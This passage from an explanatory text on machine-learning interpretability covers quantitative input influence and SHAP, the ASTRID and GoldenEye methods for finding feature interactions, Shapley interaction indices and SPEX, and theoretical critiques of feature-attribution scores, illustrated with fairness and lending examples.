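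The zeros were certain in advance, because randomising a column that a model never reads cannot change its output. More usefully, the other measures changed little. They could not be used to tell whether a model used gender, but they did show that the decisions remained about as closely tied to gender as before, through the other inputs. An auditor worried about unequal outcomes therefore cannot rely on a QII of zero for gender as reassurance.

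QII on group disparity is the measure for that auditor. In a decision forest trained on the adult data, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 0.09, while randomising gender itself narrowed it by 0.07. Randomising relationship, a column with entries such as "own child", widened the gap by 0.09. In the arrests model, randomising race narrowed the gap between racial groups by only 0.01, but randomising drug history widened it by 0.08. Drug history is correlated with race, yet the model's use of it made the gap smaller. (The charts in the paper give these changes with the opposite sign to its formula, so it is safer to compare the directions than the signs.)

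Datta and colleagues conclude that a classifier that did not use most of the adult model's inputs would be fairer. Their experiment does not show this, because randomising an input leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A model retrained without marital status could get much of the same information from other columns, as the models without gender apparently did.

They also built discrimination into the models by giving people random ZIP codes, marking a fraction of the codes as discriminatory, and refusing everyone from the protected group who lived in one. As the fraction grew, gender's QII in the adult model rose almost in a straight line, while that of marital status, previously the most influential feature, fell. QII detected the discrimination, but this was an easy test because the added rule used gender directly. A rule that worked through a proxy would have left gender's own QII at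 zero.

### Reports for individuals

Datta and colleagues then used the Shapley version to explain surprising decisions about individuals. Mr X is a 23-year-old from Vietnam who never married, left school after the 11th grade and works in craft and repair. The model predicts a low income for him despite capital gains of $14,344. In the data, only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin counted against him. His report instead ranks marital status, relationship and education as the most influential features.

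Mr Z, from the arrests data, has no history of drug use or smoking, but the model predicts a history of arrests. His report lists race, birth year and gender as the main reasons. Because QII breaks the correlations between race and the other inputs, the model must be using race itself. Auditors need this kind of finding, which correlations could not have established.

Mr Y's case shows how easily such a report can be misread. He works in fishing, has only a preschool education and has capital gains of $41,310. The model predicts a low income for him. Datta and colleagues name occupation as the strongest reason and remark that his lack of education did not seem to matter much. But the adult data record education twice, as a category and as a number. In Mr Y's chart the category has little influence, but the number ranks second, after occupation. Measuring how much his education mattered would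 require randomising both columns together, as set QII does.

### Speed and privacy

Computing QII exactly would mean trying every possible replacement for every set of inputs, so Datta and colleagues estimate it from random samples. With 37,000 samples, an estimate has less than a 5% chance of being wrong by 0.01 or more, however large the dataset is. On an ordinary computer in 2016, a Shapley report for one person took 6.9 seconds for logistic regression, 9.3 seconds for a decision forest, and 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, which takes much longer to run on each input. The Banzhaf value took about as long to compute as the Shapley value.

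Influence scores also pose a privacy risk because they are computed from real people's records. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to each published score that no single record can noticeably affect it. The amount of noise depends on how much the score could change if one record changed. For most QII measures, that change is at most two divided by the number of records, so the noise is negligible with about 30,000 people.

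Group disparity is harder to protect because one person can noticeably change the rate of a small group. Datta and colleagues treated a score as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005. They put the chance of this at almost zero for the 3,124 Black people in the adult data, but at 8% for the 311 American Indians and Eskimos (the dataset's category). Their own noise formula gives about 46% for the smaller group, so the problem may be worse than they reported. Small minorities are often the most important groups to examine in an audit for discrimination.

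### QII and SHAP

For a model's output for one person, QII with Shapley averaging gives the same scores as SHAP with the interventional value function and the same background data. QII starts with the person's complete file and randomises its entries one by one, while SHAP starts with no entries known and fills them in. Each order in QII matches the reverse order in SHAP, so the averages over all orders are equal.

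QII and SHAP differ when SHAP uses the conditional value function, as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it. Suppose the moving company hires a woman who can lift. Learning only that she is a woman lowers her expected chance of being hired from 0.4 to 0.2, so conditional SHAP gives gender a score of −0.1. QII gives it zero. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, a 2017 paper that applied QII to film recommendations, describes the method as measuring the explicit use of a feature, not its use through correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces this design to causal inference, where researchers learn what a variable does by intervening on it. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should break correlations in this way.

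QII covers more questions than SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledged when they called it a broader framework. The analyst can choose the quantity of interest, the averaging rule and the source of the replacement values. To explain why a lender refused one applicant and approved another, she can replace the first applicant's entries with the second's instead of with random ones, which is the same as using the second applicant as a baseline. She can also report the joint influence of a set of inputs, which separate scores don't show. SHAP has the advantage in computation, since the QII paper has no counterpart to Kernel SHAP's regression or to TreeSHAP.

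### Before and after the 2016 paper

The group's 2015 measure counted how often two people in a dataset differed in only one feature and received different decisions. Datta, Datta and colleagues used it to study Google's advertising, where they could create users with every combination of gender, age and language. They simulated 1,200 users and collected 32,451 advertisements. The strongest influence they found was that of language on a Spanish-language advertisement, which Google showed only to users who had set their language to Spanish.

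Real datasets rarely contain such pairs. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, found that the 2015 measure gave every feature a score of zero on 12,156 photographs of faces, because no two differed in just one pixel. QII avoids the problem by creating the missing cases and running the model on them. Sliwinski and his co-authors, one of whom helped design QII, count this as a major drawback, along with the computing time. The auditor needs access to the model, which may have to classify nonsensical cases, such as pregnant men.

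Their alternative uses only the recorded data and decisions. It gives a feature a high score if moving along that feature from the person being explained leads towards people who received the same decision and away from people who received the other one. An auditor without access to the model can use this method, but it needs plenty of similar cases. It gave no meaningful explanation for a photograph of a tilted face, probably because most faces in the dataset were upright.

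*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England staff paper, applied QII to a model that predicts mortgage defaults. The main drivers included the current interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the property's value, in line with earlier economic research. The explanations varied greatly between groups of loans, so the researchers clustered loans with similar explanations instead of relying on a single ranking. They also warned that considerable uncertainty about the model remained.

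Datta and Sen founded the software company TruEra with William Uppington in 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside data cloud*. Its product used a narrower version of QII than the 2016 paper did. TruEra's documentation page *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)* defines QII values as estimates of Shapley values that sum to the prediction minus the average prediction for a set of comparison points. These are very close to interventional SHAP values. The page also lists a form of additivity, the axiom that Datta and Sen had rejected in 2016, among the values' desirable properties. TruEra later extended its software to language models, and the data company Snowflake bought the company and hired all three founders.

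## ASTRID: finding which features a classifier uses together

Scoring features individually can hide how they act jointly. Kang, Butler and colleagues illustrate this in *SPEX* (2025) with a review that praises an actor because her acting "never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". But removing only "never" makes the model's prediction negative, so the positive effect comes from the two words together.

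QII can measure the joint influence of a set of inputs, but the analyst has to choose the set, and 16 features form more than 65,000 sets of two or more. ASTRID (Automatic STRucture IDentification) automatically searches for groups of features that a classifier uses together. In *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017) had in mind problems such as finding drugs that cause harm in combination.

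ASTRID needs a dataset whose classes are known and a type of classifier to train on it. It returns a partition, which puts every feature into exactly one group. Features interact, in its definition, if they depend on each other given the class. In other words, among cases of the same class, the value of one feature carries information about the value of the other. A partition into groups S<sub>1</sub>, …, S<sub>k</sub> is valid if the groups are independent within each class:

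$$P(X\mid C)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(X_{S_j}\mid C)$$

Here X stands for all the features, C for the class, and X<sub>S<sub>j</sub></sub> for the features in group j.

### Shuffling within classes

Nobody knows the true distribution of a real dataset, so ASTRID tests a partition by experiment:

1. Shuffle the training data one class at a time. Features in the same group move together as a block, and separate groups move independently.
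2. Train a new classifier of the same type on the shuffled data.
3. Measure its accuracy on separate, unshuffled test cases, and compare it with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data.

Suppose the classes are borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, and the groups are {age, income} and {postcode}. After the shuffle, each record in the repaid class combines the age and income of one borrower who repaid with the postcode of another. Each group keeps its relationship with repayment, but the shuffle removes any link within a class between postcode and the other two features. If the new classifier performs as well as the old one, that performance does not require the link.

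Shuffling features separately can destroy information that a classifier needs. Suppose that class A contains only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), class B contains only (0, 1) and (1, 0), and all four are equally common. Shuffling the two features separately within each class makes all four pairs equally common in both classes, so a classifier trained on the shuffled data can do no better than chance. Shuffling the features as a block preserves the pairs in each class, so a classifier can still tell the classes apart.

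### Deciding whether accuracy has fallen

Accuracy varies from one random shuffle to the next, so Henelius and colleagues make 250 shuffled training sets for each partition they test. In the 2017 paper, the confidence interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 250 accuracies. ASTRID accepts the partition if the upper end is at least as high as the original accuracy.

The p-value version comes from a longer companion paper, *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (2016), by the same three researchers. It treats the partition as a null hypothesis and computes

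$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,T(D_i)\ge T(D_0)\}}{1+R}$$

where T(D<sub>0</sub>) is the accuracy after training on the original data, T(D<sub>i</sub>) is the accuracy after training on the i-th shuffled dataset, and R is the number of shuffles. ASTRID rejects the partition if p is below 0.05. With 250 shuffles, a partition passes if at least 12 of them match the original accuracy, so the two versions apply nearly the same rule.

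The rule is lenient because a partition can pass even if it usually lowers accuracy somewhat. On one dataset in the companion paper, ASTRID accepted a partition that lowered average accuracy from 0.89 to 0.86. Passing means only that the test found no good evidence against the partition, not that the partition is correct.

### Searching for the partition

ASTRID looks for the passing partition with the most groups, because small groups are easier to interpret and contain fewer irrelevant links. Sixteen features can be partitioned in more than ten billion ways, so ASTRID uses a greedy search.

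The search starts with all the features in one group. It tries separating each feature from the rest, and detaches the one whose separation lowers accuracy least. It repeats this until no features remain in the group. Features that belong together should be next to each other in the order of detachment, because once the search has broken up a set of related features, detaching the others in that set lowers accuracy only a little more.

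ASTRID then tries cutting this order in two at every possible point. To form k groups, it makes the k − 1 cuts that preserve the most accuracy. It does this for every k and reports the largest k that passes the test. For 16 features, the search evaluates only about 150 partitions, though it retrains the classifier 100 times for each. Henelius and colleagues prove that the search finds the best partition for each k if breaking a true group always lowers accuracy. They acknowledge that real accuracies do not satisfy this assumption exactly, but say that it seems to hold well in practice.

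### Four features

The researchers built a dataset of 1,000 cases in two equal classes to check that ASTRID finds a known answer. Features 1 and 2 carry information about the class only in combination, feature 3 carries some by itself, and feature 4 is random noise. They used two classifiers that can learn combinations, a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The companion paper gives these average accuracies:

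| Partition | SVM accuracy | SVM p-value | Random forest accuracy | Random forest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0.904 | – | 0.904 | – |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 0.904 | 0.614 | 0.902 | 0.486 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.899 | 0.378 | 0.905 | 0.594 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.738 | 0.004 | 0.720 | 0.004 |

Splitting off features 4 and 3 barely lowers the SVM's accuracy, but separating 1 from 2 lowers it by about 16 percentage points. The grouping is therefore {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, which matches how the researchers built the data.

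ASTRID groups features but does not rank them. In this example, feature 3 helps to predict the class and feature 4 is useless, yet both appear as groups of one. The partition also does not indicate whether the pair {1, 2} matters more than feature 3.

The example also shows why *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* is wrong to describe ASTRID as a search for a sufficient subset of features. Such a search would drop feature 4 and return {1, 2, 3}, whereas ASTRID keeps every feature and maximises the number of groups.

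### Votes and other real data

The best example on real data uses 232 people's yes-or-no positions on 16 political issues to predict whether each person is a Republican or a Democrat. With an SVM as the classifier, Henelius and colleagues found one group of nine issues, including crime, the MX missile, aid to the Nicaraguan contras and religious groups in schools. The other seven issues, including immigration, education spending and a freeze on physicians' fees, were each on their own. The researchers describe the group of nine as roughly military, foreign, economic and social policy, which is too broad to explain much.

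The exact membership of the group is also uncertain. The partition only just passed, because the original accuracy of 0.931 was at the very top of the interval, which ran from 0.897 to 0.931. The final test used a quarter of the data, about 58 people, so the two ends of the interval differ by only two people classified correctly. The evidence that the SVM uses some issues jointly is stronger, because accuracy fell clearly when the researchers shuffled all 16 separately. A random forest gave a different partition of the same data, with seven issues together and nine alone.

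ASTRID's results were less informative on other datasets. For diabetes data, both classifiers did as well with every feature in its own group. For a dataset of vehicle outlines, the SVM needed 15 of the 18 features in one group, and ASTRID does not show which of them depend on which. Some interactions also matter little in practice. For a dataset of credit applications, ASTRID kept four features together for the SVM, but shuffling all 15 features in the dataset separately lowered accuracy only from 0.871 to 0.847.

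Henelius and colleagues call ASTRID an exploratory technique and warn that its results are random and need not be unique. For example, on a 36-feature dataset of chess endgames, the random forest's partition has 12 groups in the companion paper and 16 in the 2017 paper. The acceptance rules are almost the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the random shuffles.

### What a grouping describes

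ASTRID retrains the classifier for every shuffle, so its partition describes what a type of classifier can learn from a dataset. No partition lowers the accuracy of naïve Bayes, which assumes that all features are independent given the class. It learns only how each feature is distributed within each class, and shuffling within classes leaves those distributions unchanged. In the four-feature example, its accuracy was 0.756 for every partition, and ASTRID put each feature in its own group, which is correct for naïve Bayes but wrong as a description of the data.

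GoldenEye, ASTRID's predecessor, is more useful to an auditor who wants to understand one particular trained model. Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues tested it in *A peek into the black box* (2014) on two synthetic and 26 real datasets with 15 learning algorithms. GoldenEye shuffles data in the same way as ASTRID, but gives the shuffled cases to the existing classifier and measures how its predictions change. It can therefore find combinations of features that the classifier picked up by overfitting, which ASTRID is designed to ignore. Its weakness is that it chooses groups by a heuristic, with no significance test.

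ASTRID and GoldenEye can give opposite answers for the loan rule that approves only old applicants with a high income. Suppose we take a large dataset of the rule's decisions and shuffle age and income separately within each class. Some refused applicants now appear to be old with a high income, but they make up only about 4% of all files, while approved applicants make up 10%. A classifier retrained on the shuffled data would still approve this combination and make no mistakes on the real test cases, so ASTRID would put age and income in separate groups. GoldenEye can detect a change because the original rule would approve about 5% of the refused applicants after the shuffle. The rule combines age and income, but a classifier can learn it without seeing how the two features go together within each class.

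### Interactions between pairs of features

Shapley methods give joint effects a score instead of sorting features into groups. SHAP interaction values are one example, and each is half of the Shapley interaction index for the pair:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how much feature i's marginal contribution changes when j is also present. The sum averages this change over all sets T of the other features, again with weights that depend only on the size of T.

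Suppose a model scores the film review's sentiment using only two features, the words "never" and "fails". The score is 3 for the full review, 1 with neither word and −1 with either word alone. Whichever word is added first lowers the score by 2, and the second raises it by 4, so each word has a Shapley value of 1, the average of the two changes. The interaction is 3 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 6. A model that started at 1 and added a point for each word would give the same Shapley values, but its interaction would be 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0.

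A positive index means the features complement each other, and a negative index means they are partly redundant. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) points out that zero means no interaction on average. Two features could therefore score zero even if they complement each other in some sets and overlap in others.

The scores for words and pairs also need to add up to the total change in the model's score. In the review, they add up to 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, although the two words raised the score by only 2. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recounts that Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens gave up this property, called completeness, when they defined interaction indices of this kind in 1999. The n-Shapley values of 2023 restore it by changing the scores of the single features. Subtracting half of the interaction from each word's score gives −2, so the total is −2 − 2 + 6 = 2. These scores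 also describe the sentence better, because each word is negative by itself and the pair is strongly positive. Other indices, such as Shapley–Taylor and Faithful Shapley, give the same scores for two features but divide larger interactions differently, so an analyst with more features has to choose among them.

### Finding interactions in large inputs

The main difficulty is the number of interactions. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes Faithful Shapley interactions exactly and up to 280 times faster than a baseline method, but the largest case it reports has 20 features, which form about a million sets.

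SPEX handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It removes many combinations of words and records the model's output for each. It chooses the combinations using an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. In SPEX, the code makes it possible to recover the important interactions from the recorded outputs without testing every interaction.

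Kang and colleagues tested how well explanations predicted a language model's output when random parts of the input were missing. SPEX performed up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. This test favours SPEX somewhat, because Shapley values divide one prediction among the features and are not meant to predict the output for every possible set of words.

One case study compared SHAP and SPEX on a trick question in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people.

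SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of words interacts, its smaller subsets usually do too. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model and extracts the interactions from the trees. The method works less well when a large set interacts but its subsets don't. If the trees imitate the language model badly, the interactions they show may not be present in the language model.

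ProxySHAP reduces this risk by estimating what the trees got wrong and correcting for it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets and can handle thousands of features. But the correction is itself an estimate and can make the results worse. Its variance grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions, so the paper recommends the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For triples among 100 features, the number of sampled sets should be far above 10,000.

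These methods make large interactions practical to compute, but the results are not easy to read. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to represent a model's behaviour on one input, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than single scores. In a test on a 128-sentence text, SPEX found the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary to answer a question. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that such annotations only list the relevant parts and don't record how they combine. Matching them therefore shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but doesn't test whether it was right about how the model combined them.

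## The argument that the scores do not answer users' questions

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Suppose that a lender's model uses only income, and that it gives her a 40% chance of repaying when the average applicant gets 60%. With one feature there is nothing to divide, so completeness alone fixes the Shapley value:

$$\phi=f(x)-E[f(X)]=0.4-0.6=-0.2$$

She can learn from the score that her prediction is below average, but not whether a higher income would raise it. That depends on the slope of f near her income, which isn't in the formula. The score would be −0.2 whether the output was rising, falling or flat at that point. Most people would guess that it rises, but they would base that guess on what they know about lending.

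Even in a linear model, users cannot tell from the sign of an attribution whether to raise or lower the feature. In the earlier example, the applicant with a credit score of 410 had negative attributions for both income (−40) and late payments (−30), but to improve her score she should increase her income and reduce her late payments. She can work this out from the attributions only if she also knows that her income is below average and her number of late payments is above average.

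### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In their setup, a user sees a feature's attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of what the model does when that feature changes by up to δ. A loan applicant who wants approval, for example, needs to know whether the output rises or falls. A doctor who worries that a model relies on a watermark in X-rays needs to know whether the output depends on those pixels at all.

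The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. There are two further conditions:

- The feature is continuous, and some of the background data lie outside the range of changes that the user asks about.
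- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The user can apply any rule that turns the attribution into a choice, including a partly random one. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of choosing correctly among all models that fit the first description. Its sensitivity is the same for the second description. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

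$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin flip gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without looking at the attribution, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same score. Both depend only on income, so by linearity and completeness income's score is f(x) − E[f(X)]. Suppose that incomes are spread evenly from 0 to $100,000, and that an applicant with $50,000 asks about changes of up to $10,000. Between $40,000 and $60,000, one model's prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the other's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both models predict 0.5 for her and average 0.5 over this range, which contains 20% of people. If each averages 0.375 over the other 80%, the overall average is 0.4 and income scores 0.1 in both models.

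The model's behaviour far from her can also change the score by itself. If the rising model averaged 0.625 over the other 80%, income would score −0.1, even though the model behaved the same way near her. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature can have any score, whatever the model's local behaviour.

A separate result, in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns the ranking of correlated features.

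### Are real models better behaved?

The theorem describes the worst case, and a lender may never train a model like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output would change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. Limits from 1% to 50% of the range gave similar results.

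The test of direction is weaker evidence against the scores than it appears, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for linear models, as the example of the applicant with the late payments shows. The rule may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score then matches the effect of raising the feature. But Bilodeau and colleagues took the rule from published applications, so the results do count against the way people use the scores.

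Comparing the feature with its average doesn't always help either. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with background values that average zero. The output there is 0 and increases with x, but the average output is positive. The attribution is therefore negative, even though x is above average. For curves ax² − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a bell curve and the background values are widely spread around zero, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

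One reply is to restrict the class of models. This works for linear models if the user knows the feature averages. It also works for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, if the user sees many people's scores, because together these show the shape of each function. A single score is not enough, since the one-feature lending model is itself additive.

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a baseline that matches the question. If the baseline is the applicant's own file with $5,000 more income, income's score is exactly the difference between the two outputs. But running the model twice gives the same difference without Shapley's formula. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct checks of this kind. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided that the output cannot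 change too abruptly. That is a tenth of the runs in the earlier Kernel SHAP example. The theorem therefore still holds for flexible models, and someone who wants to know the effect of a change should make it and run the model.

### The objection from logic

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with what one can prove about a prediction. A set of features is a sufficient reason if their actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Under the earlier loan rule, which approves only old applicants with a high income, a low income guarantees refusal by itself. For an old applicant with a low income, income is therefore relevant and age is not.

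One would expect relevant features to score higher than irrelevant ones. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a model of two yes-or-no features for which the opposite is true:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain is the last row, and all four rows are equally likely. Since the output is always 1 when feature 1 is 1, feature 1 is a sufficient reason by itself and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know only feature 1, and 1.25 if we know only feature 2. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

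(Létoffé and colleagues treat outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. That would make 1.5 count as 1 and feature 2 relevant after all, so the example needs a smaller tolerance.)

Yes-or-no classifiers can have the same problem. In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, a classifier with four features outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four are 0, the zeros in features 2, 3 and 4 guarantee an output of 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest score, 0.17, against −0.12 for each of the others, because learning its value before any other feature's doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

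Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened for about 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for 0.2%. Most of these functions are arbitrary patterns, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem also arises with larger numbers of variables.

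A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature can be useful. The old applicant with a low income gets 0.2 for age, which shows that her age counted in her favour even though it could not prevent the rejection. Many people would want to know that. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a similar defence of the four-feature example because feature 1 plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. They are right about the ranking, since anyone who took the top-ranked feature as the main reason for the output would be wrong.

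### Changing the value function

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature table, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the four-feature example, each of the three relevant features scores 1/3. They prove that, with this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

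This answers the objection from logic but has drawbacks. No score can be negative, so the explanation no longer shows which features counted for the applicant and which counted against her. Computing the scores is also NP-hard for some classes of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. And the new scores don't help with Bilodeau and colleagues' problem, because income in the one-feature lending model would score 1 whatever the shape of f.

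Another version takes less computation and needs only a small change to the SHAP software. It defines v(S) as the share of cases with the same output when the features in S are fixed. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small decision trees from earlier counterexamples, with 112 inputs in all. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the new version did so for none. However, none of these trees was a yes-or-no classifier. For such a classifier, the share of cases with the same output is either the average output or one minus it, so the change can reverse the signs of the scores but not change their sizes. Feature 1 would still rank first in the four-feature example.

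### Fair division and explanation

Shapley's properties describe a fair way to divide earnings among people who each have a claim to a share, but features have no such claims. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues argue that these properties do not make the scores suitable for what people want from an explanation. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the paper includes simple models whose exact scores go against human intuition.

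Completeness is the property most open to criticism. It fixes the total of the scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this total has little to do with what happens when a feature changes. Marques-Silva and Huang instead blame the averaging over all sets of features. They suspect that an explanation should leave some sets out, even though any group of players can form in a game.

These criticisms show that the axioms don't make the Shapley value the right explanation for every purpose, but the axioms are still useful. Someone who asks why a prediction is above average has good reason to want scores that add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average. The consistency axiom also rules out real faults, such as the Saabas method giving cough a lower score in the tree that depends more on it.

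*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a weaker objection, that SHAP and many other methods give non-zero scores to features with no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a model predicts illness from a thermometer reading that depends partly on the temperature of the room, and it corrects for this with a second sensor that measures only the room. The second sensor alone carries no information about who is ill, but the model uses it, so it should have a non-zero score. The objection applies only to people who read the scores as facts about the illness.

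### How much an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a user can learn about a model from an explanation. The user starts with a class of functions that the model might be. The prediction at an input x<sub>0</sub> rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation then rules out the remaining functions that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the class less complex.

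Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a class F can fit random labels:

$$R_n(F)=E\left[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

The x<sub>i</sub> are n random points, and each label σ<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If some model in the class matches each possible set of labels, knowing that the model belongs to the class does not narrow down its outputs at those points.

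A gradient is informative about a linear function, because the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because one can bend such a function in a tiny region around x<sub>0</sub> to give it any gradient there without changing its output outside that region.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP scores are not informative about decision trees in general, though they are about shallow ones. Depth matters because a deep tree can put any few points in tiny boxes and give them any outputs while hardly changing the averages that determine the scores. They conjecture that only simple models can have useful explanations of single predictions for every input. They also find it hard to imagine that current methods would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected by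 automated decisions a right to an explanation.

The definition is demanding, however. By completeness, SHAP scores always reveal the model's average output. For deep trees this counts as uninformative, since the average doesn't limit what the model might do at other points. That may not matter to someone who only wants an account of her own prediction, but it should matter to a loan applicant who plans to reapply with a different file. The restriction to shallow trees helps her only if the lender tells her that the model is a shallow tree.

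### Adding a guarantee of stability

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose that the provider of a model publish this kind of extra information with each explanation. For SHAP, their card describes how the scores behave in a region U around the case. They define the scores as locally stable if no feature's score moves by more than its tolerance ε<sub>j</sub> anywhere in that region:

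$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j\quad\text{for every feature } j \text{ and every } x \text{ in } U$$

They prove that SHAP scores published with such a region and its tolerances are informative in the 2025 paper's sense if the region has positive probability and the tolerances are small enough.

This answers the 2025 result, but much of the information comes from the guarantee. By completeness, no prediction in the region can differ from x<sub>0</sub>'s by more than the sum of the tolerances. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01 each, everyone in the region gets a prediction within 0.1 of x<sub>0</sub>'s. This is useful to know, but it would be equally true without the scores. An applicant who was clearly refused would have to leave the region to get a different decision, and the guarantee does not apply outside it.

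Even scores that look stable can mislead users about the direction of a feature's effect. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor looks at a plot for a heart disease model, and the plot shows higher age scores for older patients. She might conclude that her patient's predicted risk would rise with age, when it would fall.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the model uses only age and angina, which are independent, and that ten more years add 0.4 to the predicted risk of the 80% of patients without angina but subtract 0.1 for the 20% who have it, for an average effect of 0.3. With two features, the score for age changes by half the average effect plus half the patient's own effect. For a patient with angina, it therefore rises by 0.1 while her predicted risk falls by 0.1. The score for angina falls by 0.2 to make up the difference, but a plot for age doesn't show that.

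The card addresses this by varying age for every patient in the region, here the 50 most similar ones, and plotting the largest and smallest changes in prediction. The doctor can read the scores as the effect of age only if the band between them is narrow. If each score depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model is close to additive in that region, and the paper gives a bound on the error. The card answers the doctor's question, which the scores alone do not, but it gets the band by changing the feature and running the model, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

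### What attribution is for

Defenders of the scores can also reply that attribution was never meant to predict the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey define it narrowly, as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each feature, and treat the effect of changing a feature as a separate, causal question. On this view, −0.2 is a correct score for the applicant in the one-feature model, because it measures how far her income moves her prediction below the average.

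This is the best reply to Bilodeau and colleagues, and it applies to some real uses. The hospital engineers who traced a fault to their record system needed to see which feature's contribution had shifted, and they could see that from the scores.

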